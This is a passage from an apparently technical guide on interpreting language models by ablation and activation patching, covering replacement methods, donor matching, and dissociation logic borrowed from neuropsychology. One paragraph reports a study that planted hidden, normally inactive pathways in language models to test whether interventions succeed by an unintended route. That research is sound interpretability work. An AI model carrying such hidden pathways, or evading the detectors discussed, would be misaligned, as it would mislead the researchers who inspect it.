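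That excess can account for most of the measured effect. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must name the person receiving an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The choice also changed which components looked important. The ranking from transplanting activations from a prompt with changed names had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from zero ablation, 0.83 with the one from mean ablation and 0.91 with the one from optimal ablation.

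A weakness of optimal ablation is that gradient descent can settle on any constant that keeps the outputs close to normal. The constant might do this by pushing later layers into a state they never enter when the model runs without ablation. It can also encode whatever the tested prompts have in common, including a typical answer if the answers vary too little.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares three replacements in a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. It tests whether different kinds of task rely on different neurons. For each task, the researchers selected the 0.1% of MLP neurons that mattered most, ablated them and measured accuracy on other tasks of the same kind. In the transplant, each ablated neuron took the value it had on a nearly identical problem with a different correct answer. The table gives the drop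 in accuracy in percentage points.

| Kind of task | Transplant | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three methods supported the paper's main conclusion, since each hurt performance more on tasks of the same kind than on tasks of other kinds. But the transplant lowered accuracy about three to eight times as much as the mean did, which Han and colleagues attribute to the transplanted values actively pushing the model towards the wrong answer. Reporting only the 32.9-point drop could give the impression that the model loses that much accuracy when these neurons are merely switched off.

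Unlike in the toy example, setting activations to zero here was not consistently worse than replacing them with their mean. One likely reason is that many MLP neurons are near zero most of the time, so zero is an ordinary value for them. Zero is much less typical for the whole residual stream at a position.

Li and Janson found that their transplant did only slightly more damage than optimal ablation. Their donors contained random unrelated names, while Han's donors supported a specific competing answer that was part of the test, so the two results may not conflict. Papers call both methods "counterfactual ablation", so a reader needs to check what the donor contained.

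### Activity outside the normal range

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how the method of disturbing a model's input affects where a computation appears to happen. They asked GPT-2 XL to complete facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They added noise to the landmark's name or replaced it with another landmark's name, then restored the original MLP outputs at the name's last token, a few layers at a time. With noise, restoration had its largest effect around layer 16, which seemed to show where the model recalls the fact. This peak was much weaker with a replacement landmark, and across settings, peaks were two to five times higher with noise.

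Zhang and Nanda also found signs that noise interferes with the model's ordinary workings. On GPT-2 small's name task, certain heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. When a different name replaced the original, these heads attended to the newly correct name, as they normally would. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that guide them restored the margin fully after a replacement but only about halfway after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, the replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacing tokens with similar ones whenever possible.

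Donors taken from real prompts reduce this problem but do not remove it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that even a mixture of two normal vectors can be abnormal. Suppose normal activity fills a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and outside the disc. Something similar may happen when the question's columns describe tungsten and the dots' columns, taken from a donor, describe gold.

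Abnormal activity can be harmless if the unusual part does not affect later layers. It can also produce the answer the experimenter expects through a mechanism the model never normally uses. Grant and colleagues give a small example with four input values and three units whose outputs are added up. A positive total means class A. The third unit computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, with negative results set to zero. To turn class B into class A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The B input (0, 0, 1, 0) then becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The total is now 0.5, so the output is A, but all of the 0.5 comes from the third unit, which outputs zero on every natural input.

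Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect such cases. They planted extra pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond to an intervention. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which interventions had succeeded only because of a planted pathway.

The distance between the altered activity and its nearest normal neighbour was a poor guide to whether an intervention worked by the right route. On a pronoun task it was worse than guessing for every model, because the interventions that worked by the wrong route tended to be closer to normal. The Mahalanobis distance, another common measure, gave inconsistent results across models and tasks. That inconsistency is a problem for tools such as *reward-lens* (2026), which flags altered activity by its Mahalanobis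 distance and then labels it harmful if the intervention has a large effect, even though a real mechanism can also have a large effect.

Liu and Chen had more success intervening on later neurons. They forced each neuron to stay within its range on natural prompts with the same output, and checked how much of the decision disappeared. This worked well when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

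In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one intervention on a grammar task, which Liu and Chen had optimised to change the answer while avoiding the model's known signal. Optimised replacements therefore deserve more suspicion than activity copied whole from a real prompt, though the low rates don't rule out unusual combinations that the test cannot detect.

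### Breaking a good run and repairing a bad one

A transplant can go in either direction. Suppose the target prompt asks for tungsten plus carbon, which is 80, and the donor asks for gold plus neon, which is 79 + 10 = 89. Putting the donor's dots into the tungsten run tests whether the original dots are necessary for the answer 80. This is called noising, even when it involves no random noise. Putting the tungsten dots into the gold run tests whether they are enough to produce 80, and this is called denoising.

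Heimersheim and Nanda explain why noising and denoising can give different results. Suppose one dot holds 74, another holds 6, and the answer is their sum, 80. Noising either dot spoils the answer, but denoising only the first gives 84, because 74 is added to neon's 10. An experimenter who looked only for 80 would miss the effect. Suppose instead that two dots each hold 80 and either one is enough to produce the answer. Denoising either dot restores 80, while noising one changes nothing because the other still works.

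Denoising also tends to overstate how much computation happened at the restored position. Activations from a late layer already include what earlier layers and positions contributed. Restoring the last dot at a late layer may bring back 80 even if the model computed the sum elsewhere and attention copied it to that position.

### Choices specific to token positions

Ablating a single dot leaves the others in place, and they may hold the same information. Ablating the whole span avoids this problem but replaces far more activity, so it is more likely to put the model in an unusual state. Ablating spans of different sizes helps to distinguish the effects of redundancy from those of an unusual state.

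The choice of layers to ablate determines whether a dot can still pass information to the answer position. In the three-layer example, the first dot's activations after layers 1 and 2 are A1 and A2. If an experimenter replaces only A1, layer 2 can attend to the question again and add new information about it to A2, which the answer position can then use. If the experimenter replaces only A2, the answer position may already have used A1. Replacing both blocks both routes. A one-layer ablation may therefore have little effect only because the dot attended to the question again.

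When an experiment changes several layers at once, the measured effect belongs to the group, not to any single layer. In Zhang and Nanda's tests, restoring several MLP layers together typically gave a peak effect at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. A result from several layers is more convincing when different methods agree. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) disabled attention over windows of layers and separately traced individual paths, and both methods pointed to the middle layers.

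Replacing only the values changes what later positions receive from the dots, but not the attention weights the dots get the next time a position attends to them. Replacing only the keys changes those weights but leaves the stored content in place. Replacing both covers everything that later positions can get from the dots. If the experimenter waits until the model has processed the dots and then swaps the cache at every layer, the dots also cannot attend to the question again.

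The effect of an attention mask depends on which attention it blocks. Stopping the answer position from attending to the dots removes both their signal and their constant support. Stopping the dots from attending to the question removes the signal they would get directly and may leave much of the constant support, so it is closer to mean ablation. But words between the question and the dots, such as an instruction to answer briefly, may already contain information about the question. The mask must also stop the dots from attending to those words, or stop those words from attending to the question. The mask should usually leave the first token visible, as Mamidanna and colleagues did.

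### Matching the donor

A transplant can reveal only what differs between the donor and the target. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. An Italian version helps find where the model represents the language, while "The Louvre is in" helps find where it represents the landmark. Neither would reveal a component that does the same thing on the original prompt and its replacement.

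For the tungsten question, a donor prompt asking for gold plus carbon changes the first number and the sum but not the second number. Hafnium plus oxygen (72 + 8) changes both numbers but keeps the sum at 80. If the dots pass on only the sum, a transplant from that donor should leave the answer unchanged. A donor prompt about capital cities would also change the task, so any damage would be hard to interpret.

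The two prompts should also have the same number of tokens, with the filler at the same positions. Prompt lengths can differ because an element's name may take one token or several, and Han and colleagues excluded pairs whose lengths differed. Many models encode position by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its place in the text, so if the donor's dots start one token later, their cached keys have the wrong rotation for the target. The values are not rotated, but they may still reflect the different context.

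The two prompts should also have the same few-shot examples, the same kind and amount of filler, and the same answer format. The model should answer both correctly, because if it gets the donor prompt wrong, the donor activations may not contain the number the experimenter wants to transplant. Han and colleagues also applied this filter. In a filler experiment, this filter selects for easy questions, including many that the model can answer without filler, so the questions it answers correctly only with filler need a separate analysis.

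The table lists what each intervention tests and a common way to misread the result.

| Intervention | Question asked | Typical false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Does the model need any of the activity here? | The position held information about the question, when it supplied a constant or acted as a sink. |
| Mean ablation | Does the model need what varies between the prompts in the average? | Unchanged accuracy means there was no signal, when the margin was large enough to absorb the loss. |
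| Noise ablation | Does the answer survive a disturbance of this size? | The damage shows where the information was, when the noise disrupted later layers. |
| Resample ablation | Does the answer survive another prompt's activity? | The whole effect is lost information, when some of it comes from conflicting information. |
| Optimal ablation | How well can the model do with the best fixed replacement? | Little damage means the model normally ignores the position, when the constant found an unusual workaround. |
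| Masking the answer position's view of the filler | Does the answer depend on reading the filler directly? | The model lost a result computed there, when the attention simply went somewhere harmful. |
| Masking the filler's view of the question | Does the filler need to read the question directly? | No effect means the filler knew nothing about the question, when it read about it through other words. |
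| KV-cache transplant | Can the donor's filler change the answer? | The filler computed the donor's answer, when it may have held only a copy. |
| Denoising | Is this activity enough to restore the answer? | The computation took place at the restored position, when it may have finished earlier. |

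## Showing that the damage is specific

Suppose an experimenter ablates the ten dots with a well-matched replacement, and the model stops answering 80 to the tungsten question. This result alone does not show that the dots did the sum. Neurologists in the nineteenth century relied on similar evidence when they inferred that a part of the brain performed some ability because a patient lost that ability after an injury there. But the patient may have become worse at many things, of which the neurologist tested only one, and an injury somewhere else might have had the same effect.

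### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this inference on a system that engineers already understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor used in early home computers such as the Apple I. They disabled single transistors in a simulation of the chip and checked whether the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall still started.

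The chip has 3,510 transistors. Disabling any one of 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385, some of which stopped only one game when disabled. If disabling a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the usual reasoning would conclude that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong.

But no transistor on this chip is dedicated to a particular game. Each belongs to a small circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, and disabling the transistor breaks any game that depends on that circuit. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games. The lesions also did not show how the chip fetches an instruction or where it keeps intermediate results.

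Better tools would not have prevented this mistake, because the chip is deterministic, the simulation lets experimenters remove any part without damaging its neighbours, and the chip does not reorganise itself afterwards. Language models offer most of the same advantages, so precise control over an ablation does not prevent the mistake there either.

Jonas and Kording attribute much of the problem to the choice of behaviours, since a game uses many operations at once. They think the lesions might have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. A set of competition maths problems has the same drawback. The tungsten question is better because it needs only two lookups and an addition, and an experimenter can write other questions that leave out one of these steps.

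### Damage that spreads

An injury can also disable intact parts of the brain that are connected to the damaged one, an effect neurologists call diaschisis. *Lesion-network mapping in task-dependent frequencies uncovers remote consequences of focal damage* (Chamanzar, Freud and colleagues, 2025) describes a man known as SM, who has had trouble recognising objects since a car accident at the age of 18. In one test, he named 61% of intact pictures, while uninjured people averaged 97%. His difficulty was so striking that damage to both sides of the brain at first seemed likely, but scans showed a single lesion of about one cubic centimetre on the right.

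The matching region on the left was structurally intact but responded abnormally to objects during some tasks. In one brain-imaging study, its responses looked normal when SM simply viewed objects and abnormal when he had to tell them apart. Attributing SM's whole difficulty to the missing cubic centimetre of tissue would overstate what that tissue does, because other regions normally share the work.

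*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) reports cases in which remote effects seem to account for the entire deficit. The researchers trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise paw movements for the task. Rats keep this skill after permanent lesions to motor cortex. Yet silencing a much smaller part of motor cortex with an injected drug made them perform far worse. In one rat that went through both procedures, the drug disrupted the skill, but a later lesion had no effect when the researchers tested the rat ten days after surgery.

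In zebra finches, the researchers could trace the cause. A region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which is thought to control the timing of the learned song. After the researchers destroyed Nif, the birds started singing again two days later, and their songs were close to normal. When they silenced Nif with the drug instead, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the unstructured sounds of young birds, or of adults without HVC.

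Recordings showed that activity in HVC dropped sharply just after a Nif lesion and then recovered, along with the song, over the following days. Practice cannot explain the recovery, because the birds in the first experiment had not sung before their songs returned. Otchy and colleagues think HVC neurons had relied on Nif's input to become active enough to fire, and adjusted when it disappeared. Nif was briefly necessary for the song even though HVC could produce the song without it.

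The researchers also checked whether the drug had leaked into HVC. They injected the same dose 300 to 500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, and the song stayed intact. This control rules out leakage but not an indirect effect through Nif's connections, and the recordings revealed such an effect.

Later layers of a language model can depend on a dot the way HVC depends on Nif. An ordinary ablation leaves the model's weights fixed, so these layers cannot adjust, and every such ablation resembles the sudden silencing. The closest equivalent to the birds' recovery is to replace the missing input with a constant, as mean and optimal ablation do. An experimenter could also retrain the model after removing the dots, but recovery after retraining is hard to interpret too.

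Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) show why in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*. They call a brain region instructive if it supplies information or computation that the task uses, and permissive if it only keeps other regions working, much like a token position with a structural role. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns, then used light to silence the primary visual cortex on some trials, which made detection much worse. But when they then silenced the region throughout every session, the mice had largely recovered on the first full day.

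When the researchers went back to silencing the visual cortex on only a third of trials, the deficit returned within a session. They concluded that mice normally use the visual cortex for this task and switch to other regions when it is unavailable for long enough. By the reasoning used for Nif, the visual cortex would instead have counted as merely permissive. So good performance after a permanent lesion does not show that a region was uninvolved. Similarly, a model that recovers after retraining may have learned to perform the task using other components.

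Quintana and colleagues also tested whether surgery alone could explain the deficit after a permanent lesion. In a separate group of mice, they damaged a region of cortex that handles touch. The effect on vision was far smaller, so the deficit depended on where the damage was.

### Single and double dissociations

Comparing several tasks and several lesions is the standard way to show that damage is specific. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the method to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955, Teuber asked what to conclude from the fact that damage to both temporal lobes impairs the ability to distinguish visual patterns. If the same damage spares the ability to distinguish objects by touch, the result is a single dissociation, in which one lesion impairs one task and spares another.

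A single dissociation may only mean that one task is more easily disrupted than the other. Karl Lashley, for example, found that damage to more than 15% of a rat's cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed its memory of a complex maze, while damage to as much as 50% left its memory of a simpler maze unaffected. This does not show that the damaged tissue was specialised for complex mazes.

Teuber therefore also looked for the reverse pattern. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while another does the opposite. If visual discrimination were simply more fragile than touch, no lesion should impair touch and spare vision.

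Two patients with memory problems show how useful this can be. In the 1960s, the dominant theory was that information reached long-term memory by passing through short-term memory. A patient known as HM fitted this theory. After surgery, he could repeat six digits in order but could not form new long-term memories of events, as if he had lost only the later stage. Another patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he replied that such a patient was theoretically impossible. KF's case helped persuade researchers that information can also reach long-term memory by another route.

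A lesion that impairs both tasks does not show that they depend on the same part, because two separate parts may lie so close together that an injury nearly always damages both. An ablation that replaces all ten dots at every layer has the same problem, since one dot might matter for addition and its neighbour for something else.

### The resource artefact

Shallice pointed out in 1988 that a single system can produce a pattern that looks like a double dissociation. Suppose two tasks draw on one shared resource, and r is the fraction of it left after damage. Accuracy on task 1 is 54 + 20r per cent, so it falls slowly as damage increases. Accuracy on task 2 is 150r − 25 per cent, limited to between 0 and 100, so it falls steeply.

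| | Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 1.0 | 74% | 100% |
| Light damage | 0.8 | 70% | 95% |
| Heavy damage | 0.3 | 60% | 20% |

The heavily damaged system is 40 points better at task 1 than at task 2, and the lightly damaged one is 25 points better at task 2 than at task 1. Someone comparing the tasks within each system would see opposite patterns and might infer that the tasks depend on two separate parts. Shallice called this kind of pattern a resource artefact. In a filler experiment, light damage could mean ablating two dots and heavy damage ablating eight.

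Comparing the two lesions on the same task reveals a resource artefact. Heavy damage gives lower scores than light damage on both task 1 (60% against 70%) and task 2 (20% against 95%), so one lesion is simply more severe. Suppose instead that ablating one set of positions, A, leaves task 1 at 70% and task 2 at 20%, while ablating another set, B, leaves them at 40% and 95%. The task 1 scores imply that more of the resource survived the ablation of A, but the task 2 scores imply that more survived the ablation of B. A single resource cannot explain both results, provided that having more of it never lowers either score. According to Davies, this pattern, called a cross-over, is what excludes a resource artefact.

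A common statistical test can miss the distinction. It checks whether the gap between the two tasks' drops in accuracy is larger for one lesion than for the other. In the table, heavy damage lowers accuracy by 80 points on task 2 and 14 points on task 1, a gap of 66. Light damage lowers it by 5 points and 4 points, a gap of 1. Although the system has only one resource, the gaps differ by 65 points, which would be highly significant in an experiment of any reasonable size.

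Even a cross-over has other possible explanations. Davies describes a system in which both tasks use the same two parts, but task 1 relies more on one part and task 2 on the other. Partial damage to each part can then produce a cross-over, even though both tasks use both parts. He also repeats Shallice's example of blind spots, in which one patient may see well at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and another the reverse. The visual cortex covers the visual field continuously, without separate modules for 9 and 15 degrees. The work done over a long row of dots could also be spread gradually along the row.

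### Reversed association

A cross-over could also come from a single process that helps one task and harms the other. For example, attending more to the filler at the answer position might help the model with sums but hurt it on questions whose answer is stated in the prompt. Two ablations that changed this attention by different amounts would push the two scores in opposite directions.

In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner proposed a stricter criterion, the reversed association. Kadlec and van Rooij define it in *Beyond Existence* as a pattern in which scores on two tasks change in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. The two pairs may share a condition.

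The ablations of A and B meet this criterion once we add the intact model, which scores 74% on task 1 and 100% on task 2. Ablating A lowers both scores, to 70% and 20%. Ablating B instead of A gives a lower score on task 1 (40%) but a higher score on task 2 (95%). A single quantity could not explain both comparisons if each score only rose or only fell as that quantity grew, because the two scores would then move in the same direction in every comparison or in opposite directions in every comparison.

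In this example, the drop on task 1 from 74% to 70% rules out a process that helps one task and harms the other. A difference that small could be noise, so it should be measured on as many test questions as the larger differences.

The argument also assumes that each score changes in only one direction as the underlying process gets stronger. Filler can violate this assumption, since Jang and colleagues found that a moderate amount improved performance but too much hurt it. If the underlying quantity is the amount of filler the model can still use, that quantity alone might produce a reversed association, because a score can rise and then fall as it increases.

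Dunn and Kirsner also held that a reversed association shows that the processes are independent. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which one process has strength p and another has strength −p², so the first completely determines the second. If a task's score is the sum of the two, it equals p − p², which rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls. If a second task's score always rises with p, the two scores rise together when p is below 0.5 and move in opposite directions when it is above. So even when the assumption holds, a reversed association shows only that there is more than one process, and those processes may depend on each other. For instance, extra dots might give a model more room to work and, for the same reason, draw attention away from the question.

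### Dissociation without modules

In 1995, the psychologist David Plaut challenged the idea that a double dissociation implies separate modules. He damaged an artificial neural network that read words by way of their meanings, and *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) summarises the results. Removing connections near the input mostly impaired the reading of abstract words, such as "loss". Removing connections to a group of units that refined the meanings mostly impaired the reading of concrete words, such as "dog". But random damage at either site could also produce the opposite deficit, so damage to a single site could produce a double dissociation.

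Malharin and colleagues repeated the test in a simpler network, with one set of connections from spelling to meaning and another among the units for meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed random connections from all 100. When they damaged the connections from spelling to meaning, performance usually fell more on abstract words, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. An experimenter who picked one copy that was worse at abstract words and one that was worse at concrete words could report a double dissociation from one kind of damage in one place. Damage to the connections among meaning units impaired performance only on concrete words, so the network had developed some division of labour.

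*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar point using a network with a single route and mechanism. The network's apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve of performance after damage. Neuropsychologists are particularly prone to this problem because they cannot repeat a patient's injury, and the most striking patients tend to get the most attention. Researchers who ablate a language model can repeat the ablation with hundreds of donors and position sets and report the whole distribution.

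Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that Plaut's result is less surprising than it seems. The abstract words had fewer features of meaning, so they relied less on the tidying-up units than the concrete words did. The two damaged sites therefore contributed differently to the two kinds of word. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call such sites modules, and he suggests avoiding the word.

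Bullinaria also argues that many double dissociations in early models came from networks that were too small. In a small network, one unit can contribute so much to an output that removing it has erratic effects, and each unit acts like a separate module. With Nick Chater, he had found that these effects disappear in larger networks, where only single dissociations remain, with items that follow a general rule surviving damage better than exceptions. Avoiding the erratic effects can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Ten dots may be few enough to cause a similar problem, so an ablation that affects one question and spares another could reflect the peculiarities of individual positions.

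He then found an exception to his own rule. Frequent items also survive damage better than rare ones, so he trained a network on rare regular items and frequent irregular ones. When the irregular items were about 30 times as frequent, the advantages of regularity and frequency roughly balanced. Light damage then affected mostly the regular items, and heavy damage mostly the irregular ones. By combining two kinds of damage, removing units and removing connections, he could produce a cross-over in a network without modules. He notes that this requires careful balancing, but that real languages contain a similar balance because their irregular words tend to be common. Facts about elements probably vary in frequency too, since carbon's atomic number must appear in far more training text than hafnium's.

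Chater (2003) makes a more general objection in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* Two tasks may use the same system except for one tiny component each. Damage to either component can abolish the task that needs it and leave the other intact, producing a complete double dissociation between tasks that share almost everything. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Chater adds that a dissociation can also arise when only one of the tasks has a backup.

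This objection applies readily to filler. A sum and a question about a capital city might share nearly all their processing at the dots and differ only in a small step that prepares the model to write a number or a name. Ablating that step could produce a clear dissociation, with damage specific to sums, but we would not learn where the addition happens. Chater and Ganis (1991) add that double dissociations can mislead even when a system does have modules, so independent evidence of modules would not settle how to interpret the dissociations.

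Davies agrees that these alternatives exist but denies that they undermine the method. They would do so only if neuropsychologists believed that a double dissociation logically guarantees separate modules, and he finds hardly any who clearly say this. (Teuber did write that conclusive proof required a double dissociation.) Davies treats double dissociation as ordinary evidence, which favours one theory over another when the first explains it more easily. He points out that reaction times don't logically entail theories either, yet nobody publishes papers dismissing them for that reason.

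The two positions overlap, because Chater accepts that a single dissociation can be powerful evidence against a whole class of models if none of them can reproduce it. Patient KF counted against the old theory of memory in this way. In filler-token experiments, a dissociation is strong evidence that the ablation did not merely break the model, if breaking it would have hurt the control task just as much. It is much weaker evidence that the model has an "addition module" at the dots.

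### Specific damage in large models

The August 2026 paper on modularity by Han and colleagues applies this logic to 46 tasks in six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers ablated the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model, and tested the effect on every other task, whether of the same kind or not. They never tested the neurons on the task used to select them, so a neuron that looked important by chance on one task would not inflate the result.

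Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points across the six models when the two tasks were of the same kind, and by 2.5 points when they were of different kinds. The table gives the drops for each kind.

| Kind of task | Its own neurons, on its own tasks | Its own neurons, on other kinds | Other kinds' neurons, on its own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
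| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Removing language neurons harms language tasks far more than removing other neurons does, and the same holds for formal neurons and formal reasoning tasks. This cross-over cannot be explained by one kind of task being more fragile or one lesion being more severe. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, and neither of its differences was statistically significant.

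Han and colleagues also checked whether the tasks might look modular only because tasks of the same kind use similar words. Grouping the tasks by the meaning of their prompts recovered the four kinds much less well than grouping them by shared neurons. In GPT-2, which handles the language tasks well but fails nearly all the reasoning ones, the neurons separated language from reasoning but not the kinds of reasoning from each other. The finer divisions therefore depend on the model being able to do the tasks.

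The damage looks more specific when the lesion is small. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points on tasks of the same kind and 1.2 points on other kinds, a ratio of about 13. Ablating the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of 2.6. The neurons selected for different kinds of task also became less distinct. Among the top 0.1%, tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of their neurons on average and tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%, but among the top 5% the figures were 14.1% and 10.2%. Some of that convergence is mathematically inevitable when larger sets come from the same pool. The results are still compatible with Chater's objection, because tasks could depend on different small sets of crucial neurons and share much of the remaining machinery.

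Although the lesions contained equal numbers of neurons, they may not have disturbed the model equally. The main experiment transplanted neuron values from nearly identical problems, and a language neuron may have almost the same value for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, in which case the transplant hardly changes it. The effect on other kinds of task may therefore be small partly because the intervention was weaker. Mean ablation doesn't have this weakness, and in Qwen2.5-32B it lowered scores on other kinds of task by only 0.6 points, though its effects on tasks of the same kind were also much smaller. The paper reports no ablation of randomly chosen neurons and no comparison between lesions that do equal overall damage.

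It also provides no direct evidence about filler, because a filler experiment tests which positions matter. The researchers selected neurons by their importance at only one position, the last in the prompt, just before the answer.

### Control tasks and control positions

A similar experiment on token positions would need at least two tasks and two sets of positions. The target task could be adding two atomic numbers, and the target positions could be the ten dots. As with matched donors, every prompt should have the same layout so that the tasks differ only in the question.

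Good control tasks differ from the target by one operation. "What is the atomic number of tungsten?" requires a lookup but no addition, while "What is 74 plus 6?" requires only addition. If ablating the dots hurts performance on the original question and the addition question but not the lookup question, the damage is specific to addition or something closely tied to it. If it hurts performance equally on all three, the dots may matter for giving any short numerical answer.

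But these control questions are easier than the target, so the model may still answer them after the ablation for the same reason that Lashley's rats remembered the simple maze. At least one control task should therefore be as fragile as the target. To find one, an experimenter can add weak noise at every position in the prompt and choose a task that the noise damages at least as much as it damages the sum. If ablating the dots then damages the sum but not this control task, general fragility is a poor explanation.

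The search for such a task could start with hard tasks on which filler gives no uplift, though the model may still use the dots on them. The tasks should also involve facts of similar frequency, given Bullinaria's results, and the model should answer them with similar margins, since a large margin can hide the damage.

Control positions test whether the location matters. The experimenter ablates an equal number of positions elsewhere, at the same layers and with the same kind of replacement. Each option has a drawback:

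- Dots before the question cannot hold anything about it, but one of them may be an attention sink.
- The instructions contain ordinary words, but ablating them can change the format of the answer.
- A neutral sentence between the question and the dots can attend to the question, so the model may store some of the same information there.

It makes sense to use more than one of these. In neuroscience, *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that silencing tissue beyond the target can exaggerate a deficit, while sparing part of the target can hide one. Similarly, ablating the word "Answer:" along with the dots could exaggerate the effect, and leaving the last few dots intact could hide it.

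Ablating equal numbers of positions may not do equal damage, since later positions may attend to the dots much more than to the instructions. The experimenter therefore also needs to measure overall damage, for example by the drop in accuracy on varied, unrelated questions in the same layout. Suppose ablating ten dots lowers that accuracy by 3 points, and ablating ten instruction tokens lowers it by 1. The experimenter can ablate more instruction tokens, perhaps 25, until accuracy also falls by 3 points, and then compare how the two ablations affect performance on the sum. The comparison with equal numbers is still worth reporting, because the one matched for damage depends on which unrelated questions the experimenter chose.

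So far, this design can show only that ablating the dots damages sums more than it damages other tasks, and more than ablating other positions does. A cross-over also requires the control positions to matter for a control task. One way to arrange this is to begin every prompt with a short note that has as many tokens as there are dots, such as "The box on the shelf holds 37 marbles". The control question asks for the number of marbles plus 25. To ablate the note, the experimenter replaces its cache entries with those of a note about a different number. This happens before the model processes the question, because the question's own positions could otherwise copy the 37. The table gives invented results that would count as a cross-over.

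| Positions ablated | Sum of two atomic numbers | Marbles plus 25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 82% |
| Ten dots | 45% | 78% |
| Note | 77% | 12% |

Ablating either the dots or the note lowers both scores, but the dots matter more for one task and the note for the other, so the results also form a reversed association. The note's effect is unsurprising, since the note contains a number that the control question needs. The 78% is more informative. Both tasks involve addition and a two-digit answer, so if noise damages them about equally, general damage from ablating the dots should have lowered both scores by similar amounts. The results would suggest that the dots contribute something to the first sum that they do not contribute to the second, probably involving the two atomic numbers.

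Experimenters who try many sets of dots and layers should use half of the questions to choose among them and the other half to measure the effect. Otherwise they may select an extreme result, as someone could by choosing from the 100 damaged networks. They should also report the results for every set they tried.

If the results held up, they would be strong evidence against breakage and against a structural role that is the same for every question. They would not show that the model looked anything up at the dots, because the table would look the same if the model had found 74 and 6 at the question's positions and attention had then copied them to the dots.

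## Telling computation from stored or copied information

Ablating a comma or full stop can badly damage a language model's answers, even though punctuation carries little meaning of its own. The model probably uses punctuation to store information about the words before it. Filler dots might do the same, so an experimenter needs tests that distinguish storing a value from computing it.

### Punctuation that holds information

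Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about characters' preferences. In one example, John loves parties, Mark hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The story ends with "John feels very", and the researchers measured how strongly the model preferred "excited" to "nervous". They then transplanted activity from a version of the story with the opposite preferences, holding the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend to other positions instead.

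Transplanting the values for the whole phrase, including its comma, reduced the model's preference for the right word by 75%. Transplanting only the values for the words before the comma reduced it by 38%, and transplanting only those for the commas reduced it by 37%. The model relied more on punctuation when unrelated text came between the preferences and the end of the story. The ratio of the effect at the full stops to the effect at the words before them rose from 0.29 with no extra text to 1.15 with 22 extra tokens.

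The researchers also used real film reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. They had found a direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative sentiment. Removing that direction at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing random directions changed it by less than one point. Removing the sentiment direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points. Replacing the whole comma activation with its mean lowered it by 19, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task was sentiment.

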